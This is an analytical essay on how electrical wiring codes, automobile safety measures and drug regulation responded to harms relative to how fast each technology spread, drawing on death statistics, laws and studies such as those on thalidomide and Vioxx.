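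Insurers needed someone to test products before they could approve them. In 1894 the engineer William Merrill, with insurers' backing, set up a laboratory in Chicago that became Underwriters Laboratories. In 1898 it published a list of approved devices and fittings. Several sets of wiring rules competed in the mid-1890s, and an installation that satisfied one could break another. Insurers, engineers and the electrical industry settled on a single National Electrical Code in 1897. The code had no legal force of its own, but cities and states later wrote it into law, and its sponsors have revised it regularly since.

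Later editions did more to prevent electric shock. Grounding connects a circuit or the metal case of an appliance to the earth. If a loose wire touches a grounded case, a large current flows and blows the fuse, whereas an ungrounded case stays live and can shock anyone who touches it. But a current far too small to blow a fuse can stop a person's heart. A ground-fault interrupter protects against these smaller currents by comparing the current flowing out on one wire with the current returning on the other. If a few thousandths of an ampere are missing, they may be passing through somebody's body, so the interrupter switches the circuit off within a fraction of a second. Charles Dalziel, an engineer at the University of California, developed a practical version in 1961.

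| Measure | Year | Homes with electricity at the time |
|---|---|---|
| New York insurers' first wiring rules | 1881 | Almost none |
| New York begins cutting down overhead wires | 1889 | Under 3% |
| Underwriters Laboratories | 1894 | Under 3% |
| National Electrical Code | 1897 | Under 3% |
| Code requires grounding of household supply circuits | 1913 | About 17% |
| Code requires grounded sockets throughout new homes | 1962 | Nearly all |
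| Code requires ground-fault interrupters in new bathrooms | 1975 | Nearly all |

Insurers and engineers had the basic rules against fire in place before 97% of homes had electricity. Two of the main protections against shock came after almost everyone was connected. Because the code applies mainly to new wiring, these protections could then spread only as fast as people built and renovated homes.

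### What happened to the death rate

Deaths from electric shock rose for decades after the first code. By 1915 they had reached about 8 per million Americans a year, and they stayed near that level into the 1940s. An item from around that time in Time's *Science* column reported about 1,300 deaths a year and warned that ordinary house current was among the most dangerous kinds for anyone with wet hands or feet. Later figures come from death certificates. *1995 National Estimates of Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* (Ault) counted 810 deaths in 1985 and 560 in 1995, and *Electrocutions Associated With Consumer Products* (Hanway, Massie and Seebruck, 2023) counted 281 in 2020.

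| Year | Deaths from electric shock | Deaths per million people | Homes with electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 42 | 0.7 | Under 3% |
| 1915 | About 800 | 8 | About 20% |
| 1944 | About 1,100 | 8 | Over 80% |
| 1985 | 810 | 3.4 | Nearly all |
| 1995 | 560 | 2.1 | Nearly all |
| 2020 | 281 | 0.8 | Nearly all |

*The 1888 figure is Brown's and covers only deaths from electric lighting.*

Electrical safety improved a lot between 1915 and 1944, even though the death rate per person was flat. The share of homes with electricity roughly quadrupled, and the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* shows total consumption growing more than sixfold between 1917 and 1944. Assuming a constant death rate per person, deaths per unit of electricity fell by about four-fifths. Some of that fall must reflect heavy industrial users such as metal works, which use a lot of power through equipment that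 few people touch. But the risk per wired home probably fell a lot too, and slow diffusion could have helped during this period, since most families were getting their first wiring under rules that earlier users had lacked.

The death rate per person fell by about 90% after 1944. Most of that fall came when almost every home already had electricity, so slow diffusion had few new adopters left to protect. Exposure was still growing as families bought more appliances, and residential consumption rose more than sixfold between 1950 and 1970. Whatever made people safer in these decades must have protected people who already depended on electricity.

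Grounding and ground-fault interrupters are plausible causes of the decline in electrocution deaths, but other things changed as well. According to PBS's *Accidental Deaths*, the death rate from all accidents not involving vehicles fell by about 80% between 1907 and 1997. Electrocution deaths fell by a similar proportion between 1944 and 1995, so better emergency medicine and less dangerous work may account for much of the decline. Habits also changed. In 1995, aerials that touched power lines caused about 10% of electrocution deaths involving consumer products. They caused only 8 of the 410 such deaths that Hanway and colleagues could classify for 2011 to 2020, presumably because fewer people were putting up aerials. But new habits can also add deaths. In the same ten years, at least 65 people died while burning decorative patterns into wood with high-voltage current, often using parts from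 a dismantled microwave oven. All the recorded deaths from this hobby occurred in 2016 or later.

There seems to be no comparable long series for electrical fires. The American death rate from all fires fell by 70% between 1977 and 2015, but *Flatlining* (Bingham, 2019) cites a fire-safety report that attributes most of the drop to smoke detectors and the decline of smoking.

Comparing cities with farms would be a better test than any national series. Most city homes got electricity before 1930, while most farms got it after 1935, when the code was almost forty years old. If delay made electrification safer, newly connected farms should have had fewer deaths per household than newly connected city homes a generation earlier. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, and it would be hard to interpret because farms had wet floors, pumps and long overhead lines, and injured farmers were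 often far from a doctor. The surviving data therefore cannot show that slow diffusion itself saved lives.

### How much slowness contributed

The case for slow diffusion rests mainly on the wiring codes. If homes had adopted electricity with a diffusion time of 4 years, starting from 1% in 1882, about 90% would have had it by 1888, nine years before the national code. Millions of buildings would then have needed inspection and rewiring. Slow adoption also gave a skilled trade time to grow. The Census Bureau estimates that the United States had about 1,200 electricians in 1880 and 15,000 in 1890, and it counted 50,717 in 1900 and 212,964 in 1920. The 50,000 electricians of 1900 could not have safely wired the country's 16 million households in a few years. Faster demand would have drawn more people into the trade, but many of them would have been beginners.

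This advantage depended on an early response, which was possible because the danger was easy to identify. A shock kills at once, beside the wire that caused it, so nobody needed statistics to find the cause. The harm was visible long before most people had adopted the technology, as the conditions for protection in the last section require. Even so, visible harm was not enough to make the companies act. New Yorkers watched people die under wires that were already illegal, and the companies resisted until the courts stopped helping them.

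The contrast between fire and shock suggests that money mattered more. Insurers paid for every insured building that burned, and they had rules in force before the first power station opened. No comparably powerful business lost money when a pedestrian or a lineman died. Employers and lighting companies could often avoid paying compensation because of the delay in liability law that Ogburn described.

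Fire and shock also differ as engineering problems. Thicker wire, better insulation and fuses prevent many electrical fires, and manufacturers could make all of them in the 1880s. It was much harder to build a cheap, reliable device that could detect the tiny current passing through a person's body and cut it off in time, and insurers could not have brought such a device into homes in 1900 by offering discounts. Both hazards spread together as homes were wired, so the speed of diffusion cannot explain why the main household protections against them came more than half a century apart. Slow adoption did make the insurers' early rules more valuable, because electricians wired most homes after the rules existed, but two generations of Americans lived with house current before anyone could sell them a device that would cut it off in time.

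## Automobiles and road deaths

Driving in the United States is about forty times safer per mile than it was in 1910, yet more than twenty times as many people die on the roads each year. Whether society adapted to the car in time depends on whether one measures risk per mile or total annual deaths.

The figures below up to 2024 come from the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) yearly series, *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The 2025 figures come from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety.

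| Year | Registered vehicles (millions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 0.5 | 1,599 | 44.7 | 2 |
| 1920 | 9.2 | 12,155 | 25.5 | 11 |
| 1937 | 30.1 | 37,819 | 14.0 | 29 |
| 1950 | 49.2 | 33,186 | 7.2 | 22 |
| 1961 | 76.0 | 36,285 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 1966 | 93.9 | 50,894 | 5.5 | 26 |
| 1972 | 118.8 | 55,600 | 4.4 | 26 |
| 1992 | 190.4 | 39,250 | 1.7 | 15 |
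| 2014 | 260.4 | 32,744 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 2021 | 282.2 | 43,230 | 1.4 | 13 |
| 2024 | 297.5 | 39,254 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 2025 | – | 36,640 | 1.1 | 11 |

*Deaths per person use census population estimates.*

The decline has continued into 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of the year, or 1.02 per 100 million miles.

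The earliest rates per mile are rough. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 1923 as the first year with an estimate of total mileage, so rates for earlier years must be later reconstructions. Even for 1923, the Council gives 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles, while the Federal Highway Administration gives 21.02. That gap hardly matters compared with a forty-fold fall in the rate.

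### Which measure supports the safety claim

The death rate per mile driven supports the claim that people made cars safer before most of the driving took place. It fell by 80% between 1921 and 1961, before there were any federal standards for car design. About nine-tenths of all the miles Americans have driven since 1900 came after 1961.

Total deaths contradict the claim, because they kept rising, with interruptions, until 1972, more than sixty years after Americans learned that cars were dangerous. Roughly four million people have died on American roads since 1900, about a third of them during the first tenth of the driving done in that time.

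Road deaths have fallen less per person than per mile driven. The National Safety Council puts the peak at 30.8 deaths per 100,000 people in 1937. An American's yearly risk of dying on the road is now about what it was in 1920, when the country had a tenth as many vehicles per person.

The death rate per mile indicates how well people learned to manage cars, but it measures harm poorly because it doesn't account for how far they drive. As suburbs spread, families had to drive farther to reach the same shops and jobs, and a family that drives twice as far at half the risk per mile is no safer. All these series also leave out slower harms, such as those from lead in petrol.

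Deaths peaked in 1972, when traffic stopped growing faster than risk fell, as in Koornstra's model. This happened mainly because traffic growth slowed. Between 1921 and 1961, miles driven grew by 6.7% a year while the risk of death per mile fell by 3.9% a year. In the twenty years after 1972, miles driven grew by only 2.9% a year and risk fell by 4.5%. Although risk was falling a little faster, deaths would still have risen if traffic had kept growing at the earlier rate.

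The improvement was also uneven. The death rate per mile rose by 12% between 1961 and 1966, and by 28% between 2014 and 2021. Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, connects the first increase with baby boomers reaching driving age.

### Who owned the street

People recognised the danger of cars almost immediately. *Putting the Car Before the Horse* (Gordon, 2024) mentions a 1900 film called *How It Feels to Be Run Over*, made when the United States had 8,000 registered vehicles. Knowing about the danger did little to slow adoption, and registrations tripled between 1907 and 1910.

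In American cities of the 1920s, pedestrians made up about three in four traffic deaths, according to Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007). History News Network's *Children Versus Cars* adds that most pedestrians killed in the early twentieth century were children. As with New York's overhead wires, ownership of the technology was a poor measure of who was exposed to its dangers.

The public at first responded to cars by trying to restrict them. Most people thought streets were for walking, trading and playing, and saw motorists as intruders. In 1906 the typical state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour. Police could hardly enforce such limits, so many people wanted governors, devices that would stop a car from exceeding a set speed. In a 1926 survey that Norton cites, 318 police chiefs favoured compulsory governors and 161 opposed them. The limits they suggested averaged about 35 miles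 an hour.

In 1923, some 42,000 Cincinnati residents signed a petition to require every car in the city to have a governor limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against the measure, and voters rejected it by about seven to one.

In *Fighting Traffic*, Norton (2008) argues that threats like this united manufacturers, dealers and motoring clubs into a lobby that called itself "motordom". The lobby set out to change what people thought streets were for. Its members popularised the word "jaywalker" for people who crossed the street where they liked. The word was a Midwestern insult for a country bumpkin who did not know how to walk in a city. Kansas City had begun arresting jaywalkers in 1912, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, a page of excerpts. By 1930 most street users agreed that streets were mainly for cars, although most city families still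 did not own one.

This response to harm came while adoption was still fairly low, as the safety claim requires, and it probably saved lives. But pedestrians bore much of the burden. Children lost a place to play, which statistics on deaths per mile don't measure. Slow diffusion gave both the car's opponents and the industry time to organise.

The dispute also affected which remedies people looked for over the next thirty years. UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, which summarises Norton's later work, describes a "Safety First" period that lasted until the 1920s, in which people held drivers responsible. In the "Control" period that followed, which lasted until the 1960s, officials tried to prevent crashes through better roads, traffic rules and training. Norton's *Four Paradigms* (2015) warns historians against concluding that Americans of the 1920s tolerated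 road deaths just because they did not respond as later generations would. They responded quickly, but they tried to change how people behaved and left the car's interior much as it was.

Public anger faded as well. Streetsblog SF's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter of Fact* (2015) describes research by a scholar named Vardi, who found that an early "moral panic" about road deaths gave way to the matter-of-fact tone in which people discuss them now. Road deaths lost their novelty long before they peaked, whereas the novelty of electrocution had helped New Yorkers get rid of dangerous wires.

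### Responses set against adoption

The number of vehicles per person in the United States took about 80 years to rise from 10% of its 2024 level, in about 1920, to 90%, in about 2000. Grübler found that cars replaced horses in only about 12 years, but vehicles per person comes closer to measuring intensity of use.

| Measure | Year | Vehicles per person, as a share of the 2024 level |
|---|---|---|
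| First state driving licences | 1903 | Under 0.1% |
| Electric traffic signal in Cleveland, often counted as the first | 1914 | 2% |
| Model traffic code for all states | 1926 | 22% |
| Driving licences compulsory in every state | 1954 | 41% |
| Federal vehicle safety law | 1966 | 55% |
| First state law requiring people to wear seat belts | 1984 | 81% |
| Electronic stability control in all new cars | 2012 | 92% |

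Some early licensing laws were weak because they did not require drivers to pass a test. Missouri was one of the first two states to require a licence, in 1903, but did not test drivers until 1952. South Dakota, the last state to introduce licences, did so in 1954 and added a test five years later.

The idea of making crashes survivable came late, even though there had long been plenty of cars to study. Hugh DeHaven, an American inventor who had survived an air crash as a trainee pilot, investigated people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded in 1942 that the body can withstand enormous forces if they are spread over a large enough area and a long enough time. A car could therefore protect its occupants by holding them in place and giving way gradually around them. Researchers at Cornell University collected evidence from real crashes in the 1950s, and Volvo began fitting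 the modern three-point belt in 1959. Unlike the ground-fault interrupter, which required better electronics, a seat belt is only a strap and a buckle, and engineers could have made one decades earlier.

In November 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of blaming drivers for injuries that better design would have prevented. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president apologised to a Senate committee in March 1966. That September, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new vehicles. The first standards took effect in 1968.

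Almost 1.5 million people had died on American roads by the end of 1965. Yearly deaths had risen by 30% in four years, so Nader's readers had reason to be alarmed. The law may be an example of a response that began only after enough damage had accumulated. By the time it passed, the car was also hard to give up. Norton describes how cities were rebuilt around driving until people who wanted to travel another way had few or no options.

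### How many lives the measures saved

Kahane, a retired NHTSA statistician, estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for more than half.

| Technology | Estimated lives saved, 1960–2012 |
|---|---|
| Seat belts | 330,000 |
| Steering columns that absorb energy | 80,000 |
| Frontal air bags | 43,000 |
| Stronger door locks | 42,000 |
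| Safer instrument panels and padded interiors | 34,000 |
| Side-impact protection | 32,000 |
| Better brakes | 18,000 |
| All others | 34,000 |

The method works backwards from real deaths. Suppose 381 belted drivers die in head-on crashes in cars with air bags. Other studies have found that air bags cut the risk of death in such crashes by about 25%, so about 510 would have died without them. Removing the belts raises the number to 879, and putting back the rigid steering columns of 1960 raises it to 1,000. Together, the three technologies therefore saved 619 people. Nobody can identify those 619 people, and the calculation assumes that drivers would have behaved the same way in a more dangerous car.

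NHTSA's later *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a larger estimate of more than 860,000 deaths prevented between 1968 and 2019, at a total cost of roughly $1 trillion. About 40,000 of those were in 2019, more than died on the roads that year. IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, demonstrated the difference between old and new cars by crashing a 1959 Chevrolet Bel Air into a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu. Measurements from the dummies suggested that the Malibu's driver would probably have walked away and the Bel Air's would have died.

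The benefits came slowly. Kahane estimates that only 2,226 lives were saved in 1972, four years after the first standards. New cars had belts by then, but most people did not wear them. According to the National Safety Council's *Seat Belts*, a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death by 45% in the front seat of a car and by 60% in a light truck. The largest gain came a quarter of a century after Volvo's belt, when states began to make people wear them. The number of lives saved per year rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to 11,300 in 1988. Safety was also delayed by the time it takes to replace old cars. In 2012, every new car had stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, but only 20% of the cars on the road did.

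Vehicle design explains only part of the fall in death rates. Kahane also estimated how many car and light-truck occupants would have died with 1960 technology and no seat belts. Dividing those estimates by total mileage gives a death rate that still falls by 58% between 1960 and 2012, compared with an actual fall of 81%. In proportional terms, about half of the improvement therefore came from other causes, which likely include divided highways, less drunk driving and better emergency medicine.

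### Whether drivers used up the gains

The economist Sam Peltzman questioned the assumption about behaviour in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Peltzman argued that drivers trade safety against speed and convenience, so when a device makes crashes less deadly, people drive faster and have more of them. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American death rates from 1947 to 1965 and used it to predict the rates up to 1972 without regulation. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new safety devices, but the actual death rate was about what the model predicted. Fewer occupants and more pedestrians died than expected.

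Between 1966 and 1972, deaths per mile fell by 25% among car and light-truck occupants but by only 3% among everyone else, mainly pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The second figure is based on subtracting Kahane's count of occupant deaths from FHWA's totals. The difference is consistent with drivers becoming more careless, but also with safer interiors protecting only the people inside. The number of registered motorcycles also more than doubled in those years, which may have kept deaths in the second group from falling further.

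Later research mostly found that riskier driving offsets at most part of the safety gain. Leon Robertson compared regulated and unregulated cars on the road in the late 1970s and found that the regulated cars had fewer occupant deaths per mile, with no matching increase in pedestrian deaths. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) found signs of riskier driving, but the engineering benefits were much larger. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) used differences in the timing of state seat-belt laws and found that belt use reduced total deaths, with no significant sign that drivers became more careless. Their estimate of the benefit was considerably smaller than NHTSA's. One likely reason is that the most reckless drivers are the last to buckle up, so each law mainly affects people who were less likely to crash.

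The long-run data are also evidence against a complete offset. Belt use reached 86% by 2012, so drivers had far more protection than in 1972. If that protection had made them much more reckless, people outside their cars should have been in more danger, but deaths per mile among those people fell by two-thirds over the same forty years. Some of that decline must reflect how much less Americans walked. Even so, Peltzman's argument now looks like a reason to reduce Kahane's total somewhat, but a poor reason to dismiss it.

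### Countries that motorised later

The typical country that adopted the car after the United States still went through a dangerous stage of rising road deaths, much as the United States had, even though it could copy American rules and import safer vehicles. *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth* (Elizabeth Kopits and Maureen Cropper, 2005) tested how road deaths change with income, using data from 88 countries between 1963 and 1999. Deaths per person rose with income up to about $8,600 a head, in 1985 international dollars, and then fell. They rose in poorer countries because the number of vehicles per person grew faster than deaths per vehicle fell, and this reversed in richer ones.

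South Korea had a much higher road death rate than the United States at a similar stage of motorisation. It went from about 27 vehicles per 1,000 people in 1985 to 98 in 1991, almost exactly the same rise as in the United States between 1915 and 1921. Korean police recorded 13,429 road deaths in 1991, or 31 per 100,000 people, while the American rate in 1921 was 12. Speed of adoption cannot explain the difference, since it was nearly the same in both countries. Korea was much more crowded. It also adopted cars later, and late adopters get a technology's full power along with its safety features. Korean drivers had modern cars and highways that let them travel far faster than a Model T.

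Korea then improved much faster than the United States had. By 2023 it had six times as many vehicles as in 1991 but 81% fewer deaths, and its rate had fallen to 5 per 100,000, less than half the American rate. The United States took about seventy years, from 1937 to 2008, to bring its rate down from 29 to 12. Korea could adopt seat-belt laws, speed cameras and crash standards that other countries had already developed, which probably explains much of the difference. Rapid economic growth may also have helped, because a country that gets rich quickly spends fewer years in the most dangerous range of incomes.

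Many poorer countries have not borrowed as many safety measures. The World Health Organization's *Global Status Report on Road Safety 2023* estimates that 1.19 million people died on the world's roads in 2021, 92% of them in low- and middle-income countries. The risk of death per person is about three times as high in low-income countries as in high-income ones, although low-income countries have fewer than 1% of the world's vehicles. Only 35 countries had laws covering all the main vehicle safety features, and manufacturers do not always include those features unless they are required to. In 2014, the charity Global NCAP crash-tested five popular small cars from the Indian market in versions without air bags, and all five scored zero stars for adult protection.

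The global trend has been better than the 66% rise in road deaths that Kopits and Cropper projected for 2000 to 2020. WHO estimates that deaths fell by about 5% between 2010 and 2021 while the number of vehicles more than doubled, although its figures correct for unreported deaths and so are not directly comparable with the projection. Latecomers as a group have therefore benefited from existing knowledge. How much each country benefited seems to depend less on how slowly its people took up driving than on whether its government required and enforced the remedies.

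## Medicines and the detection of side effects

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. Now the company must first test the drug on small groups of people, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether it can be sold to the public. These legal requirements slow the spread of new medicines, whereas electricity and cars spread slowly mainly because they were expensive. The harms of medicines are also easier to study, because regulators keep much better records of new drugs than anyone kept of early wiring.

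### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the Massengill Company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid, so its chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and added raspberry flavouring. The company checked the taste and appearance but not the toxicity. More than 100 people died, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. The FDA sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. They recovered 234 of the 240 gallons, and the other six gallons caused all the deaths. They could recover so much because the medicine had been on sale for only a few weeks and made people ill quickly.

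A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's own history. The public outcry got it passed, and in June 1938 the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act began to require evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how this changed the FDA from a policing agency that confiscated bad products into one that evaluated drugs in advance. The law still favoured speed, because an application took effect automatically unless the agency objected in time.

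West Germany had no comparable review in 1957, when Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sleeping pill called Contergan. Patients could buy it without a prescription. Mice had survived very large doses, and Grünenthal advertised the drug as completely harmless. By 1960 it brought in almost half of Grünenthal's turnover, according to Ruthenberg's *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (2016).

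One of the two kinds of harm thalidomide caused was nerve damage in the hands and feet, which some people developed after taking it for a year or more. A neurologist, Dr Voss, raised this with Grünenthal in October 1959. The company replied that it knew of no such side effects, although pharmacists and doctors had been reporting them since April. *The History of Thalidomide* puts the number of cases at 1,300 or more by May 1961.

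Thalidomide's other harm was much worse. Women who took it between about the fifth and seventh weeks of pregnancy often had children with shortened or missing limbs, a defect normally so rare that a few cases were enough to arouse suspicion. In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride suspected the drug in June 1961, after three such births at one hospital in five weeks. German doctors took longer. In August 1961, the paediatrician Weicker found that five of twenty affected mothers mentioned Contergan, the drug's German brand name, but he dropped the idea because somebody had wrongly told him that Americans used thalidomide widely without such births.

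Another German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, found the connection by asking mothers specifically about the drug. Half then reported taking it, up from about a fifth on his first questionnaire, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November 1961. A newspaper published his suspicions on 26 November, and the company withdrew the drug the next day. Doctors still registered more than 900 new victims in 1962, presumably because many women who had taken the drug before the withdrawal had yet to give birth.

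The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who reviewed the application, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate and asked for more, and the company withdrew it in March 1962.

| | West Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Time on sale | October 1957 to November 1961 | None |
| People exposed | Over 1 million regular users in August 1961 | About 20,000 patients given trial samples |
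| Children harmed | About 5,000 | 17 in the official count |

The figure of a million users is rough. The World Socialist Web Site (2012) connects it with an article in *Der Spiegel*. The number of West German children comes from *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. The American count is probably too low. According to USA Thalidomide Survivors, nine of the 17 mothers took American samples and eight obtained the drug abroad, but FDA records suggest that officials missed dozens of other children.

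### Why the American delay worked

By delaying thalidomide's approval, Kelsey probably spared thousands of American children, since the United States had more than four times as many births as West Germany. She wanted long-term data and proper clinical studies, as WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) explains, and reports of nerve damage added to her doubts. She had no evidence of birth defects when the application arrived, but the delay gave doctors in West Germany and Australia time to discover them. Americans were safer because people elsewhere were already taking the drug, and if every country had waited, none would have learned anything from the delay itself.

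Animal tests might have revealed thalidomide's harm to fetuses before the drug was sold, but nobody gave it to pregnant animals before people took it. Five months after the German withdrawal, George Somers, a pharmacologist at the British distributor, reported limb defects in the offspring of treated rabbits. An earlier test in rats could have missed such defects because affected fetuses usually died in the womb, but a competent programme using several species would have had a good chance of finding them.

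The American samples were another missed opportunity to discover that thalidomide caused birth defects. Richardson-Merrell supplied more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to thousands of patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. Because the limb defect was so rare, careful follow-up of these women might have revealed it. But the law did not require doctors to record who took the drug or what happened to them. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that Richardson-Merrell wrote to only 37 doctors when it learned of the German withdrawal.

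The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments addressed these failures. Companies now had to give the FDA a detailed plan before testing a drug on people and report the results as they came in. They also had to show that the drug was effective as well as safe, and could not sell it until the agency actively approved it. As in 1938, Congress acted on an existing proposal only after a disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to pass a drug bill for years, but it was losing momentum until people working with him leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post* in July 1962.

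### Clinical trials as a staged rollout

Companies usually test a new drug in three phases, each depending on the results of the one before. In phase I, researchers give small doses to a few people, often healthy volunteers, and raise the dose gradually. In phase II, they give the drug to patients to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. In phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group.

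The numbers of people below are typical figures from the FDA. The last column gives the smallest risk with a 95% chance of producing at least one case, calculated with the rule of three.

| Phase | People | Usual length | Smallest risk likely to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20–100 | Several months | 1 in 7 to 1 in 33 |
| II | Up to several hundred | Months to 2 years | About 1 in 100, with 300 people |
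| III | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |

These limits are optimistic, because some participants receive a placebo and one case may not be enough to implicate the drug. The main trials behind an approval often fall near the lower end of the phase III range. According to The Hospitalist, most enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

Small steps only help if researchers wait for the results of each one. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, starting the infusions about ten minutes apart. All six were seriously ill within 90 minutes and later suffered organ failure, but they survived. If the doctors had waited a few hours after the first infusion, only one man would have been harmed. Regulators later advised researchers to leave more time between the first people to receive a new drug.

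### What surfaces after approval

Because trials are too small to find rare harms, doctors discover many side effects only after a drug goes on sale. Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, followed 548 drugs through 26 annual volumes of the standard American prescribing guide, counting withdrawals and new boxed warnings, the FDA's most prominent kind. Downing and colleagues (2017), as reported in Healio's *Almost one-third of FDA-approved therapeutics had postmarket safety events* (2017), also counted safety communications, which the FDA issues to alert doctors and the public to a new risk. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, used similar measures on a larger sample.

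| Study | Drugs | Share with a later safety action | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548 approved in 1975–1999 | 10% | Half of withdrawals within 2 years, half of all changes within 7 |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 approved in 2001–2010 | 32% | Median of 4.2 years to the first action |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560 approved in 2001–2019 | 23% | Median of 12 years' follow-up |

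The 10% in the first study underestimates lifetime risk because many of the drugs had been on sale for only a few years. Adjusting for this, Lasser and colleagues estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of receiving a boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years. The FDA replied that the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002). Most of these drugs stayed on sale, and a new warning can mean that monitoring is working. Only 3 of the 123 safety actions that Downing and colleagues counted were withdrawals.

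Even so, many people can take a dangerous drug before it leaves the market. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of five drugs that companies withdrew between September 1997 and September 1998. Three of the five had been on sale for less than two years. Trials delay a drug's release but do little to slow its spread afterwards. Drugs can spread quickly because they need no new equipment. Once the FDA approves a pill, a company can advertise it to every doctor in the country, and pharmacies can stock it within weeks.

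Warnings also spread slowly between similar drugs. Timolol, one of the heart medicines called beta blockers, received a boxed warning in 1983 about the danger of stopping it suddenly. Metoprolol received the same warning in 1985 and atenolol in 1987, while three other beta blockers still had none in 2000. These delays and omissions were failures to act on a harm that doctors had already identified.

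### Vioxx

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is a famous example of a drug whose use spread faster than the response to its harm. Its main advantage over older painkillers was less stomach bleeding. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and about 20 million Americans had taken it by the time Merck withdrew it in September 2004.

The first strong warning about Vioxx came from Merck's VIGOR trial in 2000, which compared the drug with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with arthritis. Heart attacks affected 0.4% of those taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart, and without a placebo group the trial could not rule this out. A later trial, APPROVe, compared Vioxx with a placebo and found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year with Vioxx and 0.78 with the placebo. Merck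 then withdrew the drug.

That difference means roughly one extra event for every 140 people who took Vioxx for a year. Thalidomide's limb defects stood out because doctors almost never saw them otherwise, but heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so an individual doctor could not tell which ones Vioxx had caused. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The low and high figures are based on risks from different trials, and both assume that ordinary patients faced the same relative risk as trial participants.

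Peter Jüni and colleagues combined trials of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004 and concluded that the evidence of harm had been strong enough by the end of 2000. If they were right, detection took about a year and a half from the drug's launch, and its withdrawal took almost four more years. Slower uptake would have reduced the damage during that time. The patients who benefited most, those at high risk of stomach bleeding, could still have received the drug, since Dai, Stafford and Alexander (2005) found that most of the growth in the use of this class of painkillers came from people at low risk.

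### Whether faster review makes drugs less safe

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found 26.7 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the law, compared with 21.2 before it. Better detection could explain some of that increase.

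The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) tried to isolate the effect of the deadlines. They found that approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline, and that companies later withdrew these drugs for safety reasons about five times as often as drugs approved at other times. The estimate was very imprecise because withdrawals are rare. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that correcting them left the link statistically insignificant. Carpenter's team corrected the data and maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems.

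Downing and colleagues later provided some support for Carpenter. In their sample, drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times as many safety actions as others. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as the rest, so speed alone can't have been the problem. Reviewers can probably approve drugs with clear evidence quickly and spend longer on doubtful ones, which then reach the deadline. Doernberg and colleagues also found that among recent drugs, those with reviews longer than 400 days needed safety actions sooner, perhaps because the evidence for them was weaker.

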